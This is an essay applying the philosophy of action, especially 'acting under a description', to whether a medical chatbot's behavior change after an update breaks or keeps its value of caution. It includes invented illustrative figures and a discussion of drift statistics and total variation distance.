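# Action descriptions and whether a change in an AI system's behavior breaks one of its values

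## What does it mean to act "under a description"?

A single act has many true descriptions, and a person can do it on purpose under one of them but not under another. Philosophers of action say that people act intentionally "under a description". This idea bears on AI systems whose behavior changes after release, because the same change can look like the loss of a value or like a new way of acting on it, depending on how one describes the behavior.

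Suppose a health assistant, a chatbot that answers medical questions from the public, used to decline questions about drug interactions and send people to a pharmacist. After an update, it answers those questions and adds a warning. Someone who describes the old behavior as "declining risky questions" will say that the assistant has dropped its caution, but someone who describes it as "keeping people away from dangerous combinations" may disagree, since a person who gets an answer with a warning could be safer than one who gets no answer and guesses. Both descriptions may well be true of the old behavior.

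In this report, an *output* is anything a system emits, such as a text, a refusal or a tool call (an instruction that sets another program to work). An *output shift* is a difference in how often two versions of a system, or the same system on two dates, give each kind of output to the same requests. A *value* is a lasting disposition to treat something, such as honesty or users' safety, as a reason for acting. Saying that a system has values does not imply that it is conscious. *Value drift* is a change in a system's values after deployment. An assessor who sees an output shift can reach a verdict of *persistence* (the system still holds the value) or *abandonment* (it has dropped the value).

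The health assistant's transcripts show an output shift, but that shift alone does not establish value drift. A system could change its outputs because it has better information about drugs, while keeping the same concern for the people taking them. It could also lose that concern without any visible shift if nobody sent a request that tested it.

### The man at the pump

In *Intention*, the Oxford philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) tried to explain what makes an action intentional. Her best-known example is a man pumping water into the cistern that supplies a house. Someone has contaminated the source with a slow poison whose effects nobody will notice until it is too late for a cure. Party chiefs live in the house with their families. The chiefs control a great state and are exterminating the Jews. The poisoner has calculated that better men will take power if these people die, and he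 has told the pumper about the poison and the calculation. God and the Good Life's *Anscombe's Intention*, a University of Notre Dame teaching page, reprints the passage.

As the man pumps, muscles contract in his arm. The arm casts a shadow on a rockery, and from one position the shadow looks like a face. The pump clicks out a rhythm. He is pumping, making a face appear among the rocks, and beating time, and all three descriptions of what he is doing are correct.

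Anscombe sorted such answers with the question "Why?". On her account, an action is intentional when the question applies to it in the sense used to ask for the agent's reason for acting. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31*, distinguishes this sense from those used to ask for evidence (why do you think the cafeteria has french fries today?) or a cause (why did the lights go out?). Someone who says he knocked a cup off a table because a face at the window made him jump is giving a cause, while someone who says he killed a man because the man had killed his father is giving a reason, even though both explanations mention an earlier event.

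A person can also reject the question by saying "I was not aware I was doing that" or by showing that the movement was involuntary. "For no particular reason" is still an answer, though a thin one, and the act still counts as intentional. Most importantly, the same person can accept the question under one description of an act and reject it under another. In Anscombe's example, a man knows he is sawing a plank but may not know that the plank is oak, or that it belongs to Smith. Yet sawing Smith's plank and sawing the plank in front of him are the same action.

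If we ask the man at the pump why he is moving his arm up and down, he will say that he is operating the pump. If we keep asking why, he will say that he is doing that to replenish the water supply, and replenishing it to poison the household. Each answer is a new description of what he is doing, and gives his intention in doing what came earlier in the series. Poisoning the household, for example, is his intention both in replenishing the supply and in moving his arm. Anscombe concluded that there is one action with four descriptions. It is equally true that he makes a clicking noise and a shadow, but these descriptions don't belong in the series because he isn't moving his arm in order to do either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* explains that he moves his arm *because* he is operating the pump, whereas he moves his arm *and* makes a shadow.

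Millgram (2026), in *The Intention of Intention*, compares the series of descriptions to a set of Russian dolls, each wider description enclosing a narrower one, and finds a limit to the nesting. The man hopes that the deaths will bring in good government, but he has no working idea of how that would happen. On Millgram's reading, the act therefore extends only as far as removing the government, and the better world is something he hopes will follow. Other interpretations place the limit differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* continues the chain of questions to world peace, though only as what the man wants, and the Notre Dame page lists saving the lives of Jews among the descriptions of the act itself.

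In a slightly different case, the pumper knows about the poison, but when asked why he is poisoning the household, he says that he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. Anscombe held that this kind of answer does not make an act intentional, so the series now ends at replenishing the water supply. He still knowingly poisons the household, but that is not part of his purpose in pumping. Lacking that purpose does not make him innocent. In her pamphlet against honoring President Truman, Anscombe allowed that an attack on a military target may kill bystanders without being murder, but added that unscrupulousness about the possibilities turns it into murder.

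Anscombe did not think the pumper could escape a charge just by announcing a harmless intention. As Millgram notes, she discussed at length a pumper who answers an accusation of murder by declaring that he only meant to earn his pay, and she elsewhere mocked people who pass off bribes as tokens of friendship. Her account also contains something close to a test. A man who says he does one thing in order to bring about another cannot go on saying so once he admits that the other thing won't happen. Suppose the pumper learns that the poison has gone inert. He no longer has a reason to pump if he was doing it to poison the household, but his reason is unchanged if he was doing it because it was his job.

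The "Why?" question does not perfectly separate intentional actions from everything else, and Speaks gives counterexamples in both directions. A person pressing hard to make ten carbon copies may succeed, and do so intentionally, without knowing whether the tenth sheet has taken the ink. A self-deceived person acts intentionally but is wrong about why. A dizzy person can know without looking that he is falling, and that dizziness is the cause, although he isn't falling on purpose. Speaks concludes that the test fails as a definition, but that a weaker claim is still true, namely that anyone who acts intentionally is doing at least one thing in the belief that he is doing it. These cases are problems for Anscombe's way of marking out intentional action, but none of them gives a reason to think that a man who intentionally saws a plank must intentionally saw Smith's plank.

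### Hamlet and the man behind the arras

The American philosopher Donald Davidson gave the point a logical form in "Agency" (1971), reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). In his example, Hamlet stabs through a wall hanging and kills the man hiding behind it, who is Polonius. Hamlet intentionally kills the man behind the hanging, but he does not intentionally kill Polonius, because he doesn't know that Polonius is there.

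"Hamlet killed the man behind the arras" stays true if "Polonius" replaces "the man behind the arras", since both expressions refer to the same person. But if the sentence says that Hamlet killed him intentionally, the same substitution turns a truth into a falsehood, even though the event is the same. Philosophers of language call this semantic opacity. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with Oedipus, who with one blow strikes a person intentionally and strikes his father unintentionally.

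Davidson concluded that there is no class of intentional actions, because an act is intentional only relative to a description of it. If there were such a class, Hamlet's one killing would have to be both inside and outside it.

Davidson argued that an event is a person's act if and only if it has at least one true description under which the person did it intentionally. He reached this criterion by comparing three ways a man might spill his coffee. In the first, he spills it on purpose. In the second, he empties his cup on purpose, believing it holds tea. He doesn't spill the coffee intentionally, but spilling it is still his act because it is the same event as emptying the cup, which he does intentionally. In the third, someone jiggles his hand, and the spill is not his act because he didn't do it intentionally under any description.

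Whether Hamlet acted intentionally depends on how the killing is described. He intentionally killed the man behind the arras, but he did not intentionally kill Polonius. Killing Polonius was still his act, because an event only has to be intentional under at least one description to be someone's act, however anyone refers to it. Similarly, Davidson's naval officer who torpedoes the *Bismarck*, thinking it is the *Tirpitz*, has sunk the *Bismarck*, and the sinking is his act. Mistakes can be acts too. Nobody can misread a sign on purpose, but someone who misreads a sign is still reading it on purpose.

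Davidson also held, as Ferrero explains in *Intention*, that an intentional act is caused by a pairing in the agent's mind of something the agent favors with a belief that the act will serve it. For example, someone favors lighting the room, believes that flipping this switch will light it, and so flips the switch. The act is intentional under the descriptions that appear in that pairing. Ferrero then raises a case that Davidson left open. An electrician flips a switch only to test a circuit, foreseeing that the bulb will light the room but not caring whether it does. It is unclear whether she lights the room intentionally, because it seems wrong to group this either with effects she knew nothing about or with what she set out to do. She is in the same position as the pumper who was only doing his job, and Anscombe's answer for him would imply that she lights the room knowingly but without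 intending to.

### From intentions to values

It is tempting to go straight from Hamlet to the health assistant and say that whether it kept its caution "depends on the description". That runs together claims that need separate support:

1. An act has many true descriptions.
2. Whether an act is intentional depends on the description.
3. Whether an act honors a value depends on the description.

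Hardly anyone disputes that a pumping can also be a poisoning, but philosophers disagree about how to count acts. If a man poisons somebody who dies a week later, it is odd to say that the poisoning and the killing are one event, and Davidson himself changed his mind about how to handle the timing. The count matters little here, because a person who sees four acts at the pump, where Anscombe saw one act with four descriptions, still has to decide which of the four to blame the man for.

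Exchanging the names in the Hamlet sentences also gives good support to the claim that whether an act is intentional depends on how it is described. It doesn't automatically follow that whether an act honors a value depends on description too. Many properties belong to a thing however one refers to it. A desk weighs the same whether one calls it "my desk" or "the only brown thing in the room". A closer example comes from Davidson's theory, in which an event that is an act is an act under every description. Honoring a value could depend on description, as being intentional does, or be independent of it, as being an act is, and either view needs an argument.

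In a variation on Shakespeare's play, suppose Hamlet had promised Ophelia never to harm her father, Polonius. He would have broken the promise by killing Polonius behind the arras, however the killing is described. The same is true of breaking a value, if a value is a standard that conduct meets or fails to meet. But the killing would be poor evidence that Hamlet had stopped caring about the promise, because he didn't know whom he was stabbing. To tell whether he still cared, Ophelia would have to know what he took himself to be doing.

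Ophelia's question is the one that bears on values in the sense defined above, as dispositions to treat something as a reason. People answer Anscombe's "Why?" by giving reasons, and those reasons apply to an act under some descriptions but not others. So whether an act *expresses* a value depends on the description under which the agent had a reason to do it. This argument for the claim about values is an inference from Anscombe and Davidson, who wrote about people and did not apply their work to drifting values in machines. It also assumes there is a fact about which description the agent acted under, and whether there is any such fact for an AI system's outputs is a hard question.

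Even when nothing differs in the agent's mind, verdicts on an act can vary because the judge chooses how to describe it. Anscombe encountered this in 1956, when she opposed Oxford's plan to give Truman an honorary degree and called him a murderer for the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In *The Intended and Unintended Consequences of Intention*, Wiseman reads *Intention* as a product of that dispute and others like it. One defense of Truman, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, was that he had killed nobody and merely signed a piece of paper. He had signed it, but in Anscombe's view he had also chosen to kill innocent people as a means to an end, and the harmless description did not make the other one less true.

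Anscombe defended the Catholic teaching that forbids contraception but permits couples to avoid conception by using infertile days. She said that the further aim may be the same but the acts themselves are of different kinds, much as forging a check is a bad kind of act even when the money goes to the needy. Bernard Williams and Michael Tanner replied in 1972 that she had forgotten her own thesis. They argued that kinds of act also have many descriptions, and that couples who keep to infertile days are also taking steps to make sex infertile. They charged her with picking the descriptions that gave her the result she wanted. Whoever was right about contraception, it is fair to raise the same charge against any verdict of this sort. The pump example doesn't answer it, because the example shows how to find the descriptions under which a man acts intentionally, but not which of them a moral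 rule is about.

An act can serve one value and violate another without paradox. Millgram quotes a later example of Anscombe's in which somebody signs a petition, thereby joins a campaign to have people tortured under interrogation, and thereby keeps a promise. Signing serves the value of fidelity and violates the value of humanity. The health assistant is a harder case because only one value, caution, is at stake, and two descriptions of the same update lead to opposite verdicts on it.

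The assistant also differs from Hamlet and the pumper in that the question isn't about a single act. One answer about one pair of drugs is little evidence of a lasting disposition, so an assessor compares patterns of behavior before and after the update. Patterns, like acts, have several true descriptions. "It declines questions about drug interactions" was true only of the old version, but "It avoids leaving people exposed to a dangerous combination" may be true of both. The old version's refusals fitted two values equally well. It might have treated the topic as a reason to stay silent, or it might have treated danger to the user as a reason to do whatever lowers it. If the caution was about the topic, the assistant has abandoned it, but caution about the danger may have persisted, provided that the warnings work.

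## How far can an act be redescribed by its consequences?

We can say that the old health assistant declined questions about drug interactions, which describes only its output, or that it kept people away from dangerous combinations, which describes what happened after they closed the chat and decided what to take. People often move from the first kind of description to the second, usually without objection. Philosophers call this kind of stretching the "accordion effect". They disagree about how far it can go, since some stretched descriptions are plainly false.

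### The accordion effect

Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher, named the accordion effect in "Action and Responsibility" (1965). In his example, Jones opens a door and startles Smith, who is inside. Smith dies of a heart attack. We can say that Jones's opening the door caused the death, that his startling Smith caused it, or simply that Jones killed Smith. Jones's bodily movements are the same under all three descriptions. A narrow description of the act treats the death as a consequence, while a wide one includes it in the act.

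In "Agency", Davidson illustrated the effect with a man who moves his finger and so flicks a switch, turns on a light, illuminates a room and alerts a prowler. The man does all of these things, even if he doesn't know the prowler is there. As long as he moves his finger intentionally under some description, each further consequence gives another true description of what he does, and Davidson saw no clear limit to how far this could go.

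Feinberg and Davidson did not have quite the same effect in mind. Michael Bratman, another American philosopher of action, distinguished two principles in 2006, and Fockner (2013), in *What is the accordion effect?*, sets them side by side:

- Principle F, after Feinberg: when an agent's act causes some change in a thing, there is often, though not always, a specific transitive verb for causing that change, and it is true that the agent did what the verb names. Where there is such a verb, we have an instance of the accordion effect.
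- Principle D, after Davidson: an agent causes what his actions cause.

"Kill" is a verb for causing a death, so F covers the case of Jones and Smith. But F doesn't cover a driver who runs a stop light and causes an accident, because, as the philosopher John Atwell pointed out, English has no verb for causing an accident. Under principle D, the driver caused the accident because his driving caused it, whether or not there is a verb for this. Bratman found it artificial for a principle about action to depend on which verbs a language happens to contain.

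Fockner defends Feinberg by considering why Feinberg wanted the accordion effect. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had argued in 1949 that sentences about actions mainly serve to ascribe responsibility. Critics objected that this was true only of offenses and poor performances. Feinberg wanted to extend Hart's claim to ordinary actions, so he took sentences like "Jones killed Smith" and made their implicit causal claim explicit. "Jones caused Smith's death" already states the causation, so Feinberg didn't count it as a case of the accordion effect. Davidson started with a small act and added its effects, and Fockner concludes that Feinberg's version of the effect is Davidson's in reverse.

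This explains why Feinberg cared about verbs, but I doubt that direction is the only difference, because the principles support different sentences. D supports "Jones caused Smith's death", which someone can accept while objecting to "Jones killed Smith". In *Intentions and Consequences*, a doctoral dissertation on how to describe acts, Miller (1975) objects to "Jones killed Smith". He grants that the sentence is true but thinks it would mislead anyone who hadn't heard about the door.

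The choice of verb matters just as much with an AI system. Davidson noted that some verbs, such as "lie" and "cheat", describe actions that can only be intentional. Suppose an assistant gives a wrong answer and a user believes it. If the assistant is an agent at all, principle D supports saying that it caused a false belief. But adding more effects to that description cannot justify saying that it lied, because a false belief can come about without the intention that a lie requires.

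### Agency and intention

Davidson held that the accordion effect applies only to agents. If Jones swings a bat that hits a ball that breaks a window, then Jones broke the window. The bat's movement also caused the breakage, but we don't say that the bat broke the window. We do say that the ball broke it, which Davidson took as shorthand for saying that the ball's motion caused the breakage. In another of his examples, a naval officer presses a button, thinking it will bring him tea, and it fires a torpedo that sinks the *Bismarck*. The officer has sunk the *Bismarck*. If a wave had thrown him against the button with the same result, he would not have sunk it, because he would not have been doing anything intentionally.

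A chatbot might turn out to be more like the ball than the officer. "The assistant kept her safe" could still be true, but only in the way that a railing keeps people safe. The sentence would then describe an effect of the chatbot's outputs, not an act. We use the same words for effects and acts, so how natural the sentence sounds is no evidence that the assistant is an agent.

Even when an act clearly has an agent, the accordion effect doesn't show in what respect the act was intentional. Davidson imagined a man who says "your bat is on hackwards" and thereby offends his companion. The man did both things, but he may not have intended either. Similarly, the man who flipped the switch alerted the prowler, but it doesn't follow that he wanted to.

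This limits what we can learn about values from a wide description. A value, as defined earlier, is a disposition to treat something as a reason, but the accordion effect lets us describe an act by its consequences whether or not they were anybody's reason for it. Suppose the old assistant refused drug questions only because training had made it avoid the topic, and that fewer people took dangerous combinations as a result. "It kept people away from dangerous combinations" would then be true of it, just as "he alerted the prowler" is true of the man. If the new version's warnings worked equally well, the same description would be true of both versions. That wouldn't show that concern for users' safety had persisted, since the old version might never have had any. The assessor would also need evidence that users' safety was a reason for the outputs.

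Wide descriptions are also harder to check. We can tell from transcripts that the assistant declined a question, but to find out whether declining kept anyone away from a dangerous combination, we need to know what people did next and what they would have done if they had received an answer.

### When someone else acts in between

Atwell restated Feinberg's idea as a general rule that when a person's act X brings about Y, we may say that the person did Y. He then gave cases in which the rule leads from a truth to a falsehood, several of which Miller discusses. Jenkins causes Murphy's promotion by telling the head of a corporation about Murphy's superior record, but Jenkins does not promote Murphy, because he has no authority to promote anyone. Baker bribes officials into approving a proposal, but Baker does not approve it. Lack of authority can't explain another case, in which Jones threatens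 to hurt Smith unless Smith breaks a window, and Smith breaks it. Jones is able to break windows and bears some responsibility for this one, but it is false that he broke it.

These cases refute the general rule. Miller treats them as refuting Feinberg too, but Feinberg's own position was more careful. He recognized that causing someone to move a finger is not the same as moving that person's finger, and principle F includes the words "though not always" for this sort of reason. The cases don't contradict principle D, since Jenkins did cause the promotion.

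Ruth Macklin, an American philosopher, had already proposed a test that explains what goes wrong in these cases, her "intervening agent" principle (1967). In all of them, a second person acts between the first person's act and the outcome. Under the principle, we may redescribe someone's act by its consequence only if the description of the consequence could logically also describe that person's act. Murphy's superior promoted him, so "promoting Murphy" can't describe what Jenkins did. If the second person acts intentionally, that act is their own, even if the first person's act caused it. Miller adds the extreme case of a man whose cruelty drives his wife to suicide. Nobody can commit another person's suicide, so the suicide isn't his act, though others may rightly blame him for her death.

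Davidson considered a similar case in a footnote. Jones intentionally causes Smith to shoot Clifford dead, and Smith does so intentionally. Davidson wrote that we certainly won't say that Jones shot Clifford, and that we may or may not say that Jones killed him. He still thought that principle D would hold, so that if Jones's action caused the death, then Jones caused the death. Someone might object that Jones didn't cause it, because Smith's own decision came in between. Davidson answered that, in that case, Jones's *action* didn't cause it either, so the principle would still hold.

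None of these philosophers had chatbots in mind, so what follows is an inference from their work. It seems a useful one to draw, because an assistant that only produces text affects people's health mostly through what they decide to do with the text. Suppose a woman who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks the health assistant whether she can also take ibuprofen for a sore back. The combination raises the risk of bleeding, but the assistant tells her that it is safe. She takes both drugs and has a stomach bleed. If we grant for the sake of the example that the assistant is an agent, we can sort the descriptions of what it did like this:

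| What the assistant did | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It told her that the drugs were safe together | True | This describes the output and nobody else's act |
| It took the two drugs together | False | She did that |
| It prescribed ibuprofen | False | It has no authority to prescribe, and still wouldn't have prescribed anything if a doctor had copied out its advice |
| It caused her to take both drugs | True | Causing someone's act is different from performing it |
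| It caused the bleed | True, unless her decision broke the causal chain | Principle D |
| It injured her | Open to dispute | The verb names a harm, and her own act came in between |

The last row resembles the question of whether Jones killed Clifford, which Davidson left open. But another of his examples suggests that the answer here should be yes. A murderer poisons someone's morning grapefruit. The victim presumably eats the grapefruit intentionally, yet nobody doubts that the poisoner killed him. The household in Anscombe's pump example also drink the water themselves. Macklin's principle allows us to say that the poisoner killed the man who ate the grapefruit, though not that the poisoner ate it.

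The difference seems to lie in the description under which the second person acts. The victim intentionally eats a grapefruit, but he doesn't intentionally eat poison. The woman intentionally takes a painkiller, but she doesn't intentionally take a dangerous combination, because the assistant has just told her it is safe. If the assistant had warned her properly and she had taken both drugs anyway, she would have run the risk knowingly, and it would be much harder to argue that the assistant had injured her.

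So the warning in the updated version lowers the number of accidents, and it also changes what we can truly say the assistant did to a user who reads and understands it and then goes ahead. The same reasoning limits how much credit the old version deserves. "It sent people to a pharmacist" is true if it means that the assistant told them to go. Whether they went was up to them, and some presumably stayed at home and guessed.

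Macklin's principle therefore allows most wide descriptions and rules out the ones that name what the user did. It also doesn't stop anyone from describing a killing or a deception only by its good effects. The philosopher Eric D'Arcy thought we are not normally allowed to describe such important acts that way.

### One act or several?

Davidson held that when an act is redescribed by its consequences, the description grows but the act stays the same. Talk of stretching can suggest that the act itself grows, and he thought Feinberg had made this mistake, at least in places. In Davidson's example, a queen moves her hand so as to pour poison into the king's ear, and the king dies. If her act grew to include his death, it would last longer than the movement of her hand, so the two couldn't be the same event. But once she has moved her hand, she needs to do nothing more for the poison to kill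 him. Moving her hand was doing something that caused his death, which is the same as causing his death, and causing his death was killing him. So her killing the king was the same event as her moving her hand. Davidson concluded more generally that "we never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature."

Alvin Goldman disagreed in *A Theory of Human Action* (1970). *Act individuation and basic acts* (2004) summarizes his arguments, which rest mainly on Leibniz's law, the principle that if x and y are the same thing, whatever is true of x is true of y. Suppose John kills Smith by pulling a trigger. His pulling the trigger caused the gun to go off, but it seems wrong to say that his killing Smith did. If the pulling and the killing have different effects, they must be two acts. Or suppose John's piano playing wakes Smith and puts Jones to sleep. John's playing woke Smith, but his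 putting Jones to sleep didn't.

Goldman also argued from the use of the word "by". John killed Smith by pulling the trigger, but he did not pull the trigger by killing Smith. Nothing can stand in a one-way relation to itself, so again the killing and the pulling seem to be two acts.

Goldman holds that an act is a person's having a certain property at a certain time, such as the property of flipping a switch. Flipping a switch and turning on a light are different acts because a person can do one without the other, for example when the bulb is dead. To explain how such acts are related, he described several ways one act can generate another. The link can be causal, as with the switch and the light, or conventional, as when someone checkmates an opponent by moving a chess piece or greets someone by waving.

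The convention cases help show what makes a description of an AI system's behavior narrow. When the assistant writes "please ask a pharmacist", it declines the question. "Declined" tells us more than which words appeared, but the conventions of language make it true as soon as the words appear. Whether "kept her safe" is true also depends on what the user did afterward.

Anscombe defended the one-act view in her 1979 essay "Under a Description", collected in *Metaphysics and the Philosophy of Mind*. Some readers had thought that an "act under a description" was a peculiar kind of object, distinct from the act. She replied that the phrase goes with what we say *about* the act. Someone who intentionally puts a book down on a table, and unintentionally puts it down on a puddle of ink, performs one act, just as someone who receives two salaries in two different capacities is one person. She argued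 that this doesn't breach Leibniz's law, any more than Socrates breaches it by being taller than Theaetetus but not taller than Plato. If anyone asks what the act *is* that has all these descriptions, the proper answer is to give one of them, whichever the questioner prefers.

That deals with intention, but Goldman's trigger example is about causes. Causal claims don't usually change from true to false when we refer to the same event in a different way, so Anscombe needed a separate reply. She suggested saying that the act which, as things turned out, was the killing of Smith caused the gun to go off. I think this is a good answer, because the objection relied on the original sentence sounding odd, and the reworded one doesn't. Someone who holds that there is only one act can also say that "by" connects two descriptions, not two acts.

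The timing of a killing is more awkward for the one-act view. Suppose that A shoots B at dawn and B dies at dusk. If the shooting was the killing, then A killed B at dawn, hours before B died. Davidson was willing to accept that. In "The Time of a Killing" (1971), Judith Jarvis Thomson argued instead that any period given as a true answer to "When did A kill B?" must include both the shooting and the death. But her view also has the strange result that, if A had died at noon, part of the killing would have taken place after A's death.

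Bennett, in *Shooting, Killing, and Dying*, agreed with Thomson that the question has no fully satisfactory short answer, because "at dawn" suggests that B died at dawn and "at dusk" suggests that A did something at dusk. But he did not think this made the time of a killing hazy. The problem was still open in 2020, when *Events, processes and the time of a killing* proposed a new solution, which is to think about processes instead of looking for an event that corresponds to the killing.

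The timing problem is a practical one for an assessor of the health assistant. Anscombe held that some descriptions of an act become true only later. If the woman on warfarin goes to hospital two weeks after her chat, the assistant's reply becomes "the answer that put her in hospital" only then. Someone who reads the transcripts the day after an update can tell whether the narrow descriptions are true, but many of the wide ones aren't true or false yet, or at least nobody can know which.

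The assessor doesn't have to decide how many acts there were, though. Suppose the new version answers the woman's question correctly, with a warning, and she leaves the ibuprofen in the cupboard. On Davidson's view, the assistant has done one thing, which we can describe as answering a risky question or as lowering her risk of a bleed. The assessor has to ask which description the value of caution is about. On Goldman's view, these are at least two acts, and the assessor has to ask which one the value is about. On both views, the verdict depends on whether the old caution was about the topic or the danger.

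One of Goldman's examples works the same way. A man repays a debt to Smith in silver dollars because he knows that Smith likes them. Repaying the debt is his duty, but repaying it in silver dollars goes beyond that duty. Goldman saw two acts here, one of which is generous. Davidson could reply that there is only one act, which is generous under one description and merely required under another. On either view, we have to consider the coins as well as the debt to judge the man's generosity.

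The way we count acts would matter if we measured a system by the number of acts it performed, since on Goldman's view a single reply can contain a great many. Counting replies is simpler, because people who accept Goldman's view and people who reject it can agree on how many replies the assistant sent.

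## How can one shift in outputs both keep and break a value?

Suppose 1,000 people ask the health assistant about drug interactions, and an assessor puts their questions to the versions before and after the update. The old version declines 900 and answers 100, while the new version declines 200 and answers 800. Both tell every user to see a pharmacist. These figures, like all the others about the assistant, are invented.

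Suppose that 3% of the people turned away guess and come to harm, and that 1% of the people who get an answer misread it and come to harm. With the old version, 27 of the 900 people turned away and 1 of the 100 who get an answer come to harm, or 28 in all. With the new version, 6 of the people turned away and 8 of those who get an answer come to harm, or 14 in all.

With one assumption changed, people who can't get an answer from the assistant go to a good new public website on drug interactions, and only 0.5% of them come to harm. The old version then averages 5.5 harms per 1,000 questions, and the new one averages 9.

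| Description | Old version | New version | Verdict it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| It declines risky questions | 90% | 20% | Abandonment |
| It refers users to a professional | 100% | 100% | Persistence |
| Its users come to harm, if 3% of those turned away do | 28 in 1,000 | 14 in 1,000 | Persistence |
| Its users come to harm, if 0.5% of those turned away do | 5.5 in 1,000 | 9 in 1,000 | Abandonment |

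The update moves a net 700 people from being turned away to getting an answer, so it changes the number of harms by 700 times the difference in harm rate between those two groups. It reduces harm if people who get an answer are harmed less often than people who are turned away, and increases harm if they are harmed more often. If the harm rate were 1% in both groups, the number of harms would stay the same.

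Real harm rates would be hard to find. The old version presumably declined the most dangerous questions, so the people it turned away might come to harm more often than the people it answered, even if turning them away protected them. An assessor who compared these two groups in the old logs could wrongly conclude that the update benefits users. Assigning users to the two versions at random and tracking how often each group comes to harm would be better.

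The 100% in the table is also somewhat suspect, because a developer could get it by adding one sentence to the end of every reply, whatever the rest of the reply said.

There is no contradiction in any of this, because "caution" can mean caution about the topic or about the danger.

### What the drift statistic D measures

*RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a framework for judging deployed language-model systems, proposes a statistic, D, for comparing two consecutive versions of a system. Each version maps a request to an outcome, such as answering, abstaining, passing the case to a person or authorizing an action. D is the probability that the two versions produce different outcomes for a request drawn at random from those the system receives. An assessor estimates D on a fixed set of test requests.

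The totals in our example don't determine D, because D depends on *which* questions each version declines. Let b be the number of questions that the old version answered and the new one declines. The rest follows from the totals:

| | New version declines | New version answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version declines | 200 − b | 700 + b | 900 |
| Old version answers | b | 100 − b | 100 |
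| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The versions disagree on 700 + 2b questions. The old version answered only 100 questions, so b is between 0 and 100, and D is between 0.7 and 0.9. If D is 0.7, the new version answers every question the old one did and 700 more. If D is 0.9, it declines every question the old version answered. Those might be harmless questions about vitamin C and tea, and an assessor would want to know why the assistant now declines them.

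The lower limit on D follows from a general result. The *total variation distance* between two versions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of outputs. Here it is 0.7, the difference between declining 90% of the time and declining 20% of the time. The textbook *Information Theory* (Polyanskiy and Wu, 2023) proves that this distance equals the smallest probability of disagreement that any pairing of the two versions' outcomes can give. D uses one such pairing, question by question, so it can be larger than the distance but never smaller.

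Chatbots also choose their words partly at random, which can inflate D. If the old version declined each question with probability 0.9, independently each time, two runs of that version would disagree on 18% of questions on average. An assessor should therefore compare two runs of the old version before attributing every disagreement to the update.

D gives no information about values. It is the same whether harms fall from 28 to 14 or rise from 5.5 to 9. It also depends on the list of outcomes, since D would be zero if the assessor recorded only whether each reply mentions a pharmacist. Abbas and colleagues recommend D as a way to find requests that need inspection and don't present it as a measure of values. They point out that a nonzero D is not in itself a failure, because an update may improve outcomes, and that D doesn't detect changes in an answer's content when the type of outcome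 stays the same.

### Relabeling can hide a shift but not create one

An assessor who dislikes a verdict can try describing the outputs differently, but relabeling both versions' outputs by the same rule can only reduce the total variation distance or leave it unchanged. This is the data-processing inequality.

The proof starts with any set of labels, such as all the ones that count as cautious. The probability that a version gets a cautious label is the probability that it produces an output labeled cautious. So any gap between two versions in the probability of a set of labels is also a gap in the probability of a set of outputs. The distance between the outputs is the largest gap for any set of outputs, so the distance between the labels can't exceed it. Cifuentes (2026) gives this argument in an appendix to *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, which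 studies why different neural networks might form similar internal representations.

The two versions of the assistant might never produce the same reply word for word, which would put them at a distance of 1, the maximum. If we label each reply only as declining or answering, the distance is 0.7. If we label it only by whether it refers the user to a professional, the distance is 0.

The same limit applies when a label depends partly on chance, as harm does. *A numbers-on-foreheads game* (2015), a mathematical paper, covers this case by adding a random draw that is independent of the outputs. Suppose a hundred-sided die is rolled for each user. A person turned away comes to harm on a 1, 2 or 3, and a person who gets an answer only on a 1. The die works the same way for both versions, so it can't add to the difference between them. Here it removes most of that difference, leaving harm rates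 of 2.8% and 1.4%, a distance of only 0.014.

Using another standard measure wouldn't avoid the limit either, because Polyanskiy and Wu prove the inequality for all f-divergences, the family of measures that includes total variation.

This makes it much easier to hide drift by relabeling than to invent it. Someone who wants to report no change can always find a label coarse enough to give a distance of zero, so a zero is weak evidence that the value persisted. Inventing drift requires a real shift in outputs, but that is a limited safeguard because updates usually change the wording of replies, and rewording alone can produce a large distance.

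A small distance can matter a great deal. If the assistant gets a million questions a month, a distance of 0.014 means 14,000 fewer people are harmed each month. If only 0.5% of the people turned away come to harm, the distance between the harm rates is 0.0035, which means 3,500 more people are harmed each month. An assessor who dismissed every distance below 0.05 would miss both changes.

Severity matters as well as frequency. By a theorem in Polyanskiy and Wu's book, if the loss from a single reply can't exceed some maximum, the average losses of two versions differ by at most that maximum times the distance D. This is reassuring when the worst outcome is an upset stomach, but much less so when it is a fatal bleed. If an update changes one reply in 10,000, and each changed reply now approves a lethal combination, D is only 0.0001, but 100 people in a million receive a lethal answer. Abbas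 and colleagues similarly point out that optimizations that speed up a system but slightly reduce its average accuracy can be harmful if the lost accuracy falls on rare, severe cases.

### When the world changes

The data-processing inequality applies only if a given output leads to each consequence with the same probability for both versions. This condition fails if the website appears between the two measurements.

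Suppose the developer never updates the assistant. It declines the same 900 questions in 1,000, in the same words, before and after the website launches, but harms still fall from 28 to 5.5. Under the description "keeps its users from harm", the assistant seems to have become far more cautious, although its outputs haven't changed. If the website later closed, the assistant would seem to have become far less cautious.

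Cifuentes proves that, in this kind of case, the distance between the consequences is at most the distance between the outputs plus the largest change in what any one output leads to. Here the outputs are identical, so the first term is zero. The website lowers the harm rate for people turned away by 2.5 percentage points and doesn't change the other rate, so the second term is 0.025. The actual distance is 0.0225, which is within the bound and comes entirely from the world outside the assistant.

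It gets more confusing when the update and the website arrive together:

| Harms per 1,000 questions | Before the website | After the website |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 28 | 5.5 |
| New version | 14 | 9 |

An assessor who measured harms before and after the update would see a fall from 28 to 9 per 1,000 questions and might credit the update. But the old version would have caused only 5.5 under present conditions, so the update now adds 3.5 harms per 1,000 questions. Under the earlier conditions it would have prevented 14, so no single number describes its effect on safety. Comparing the versions requires reading down a column, which means estimating what would have happened with a version that is no longer in use.

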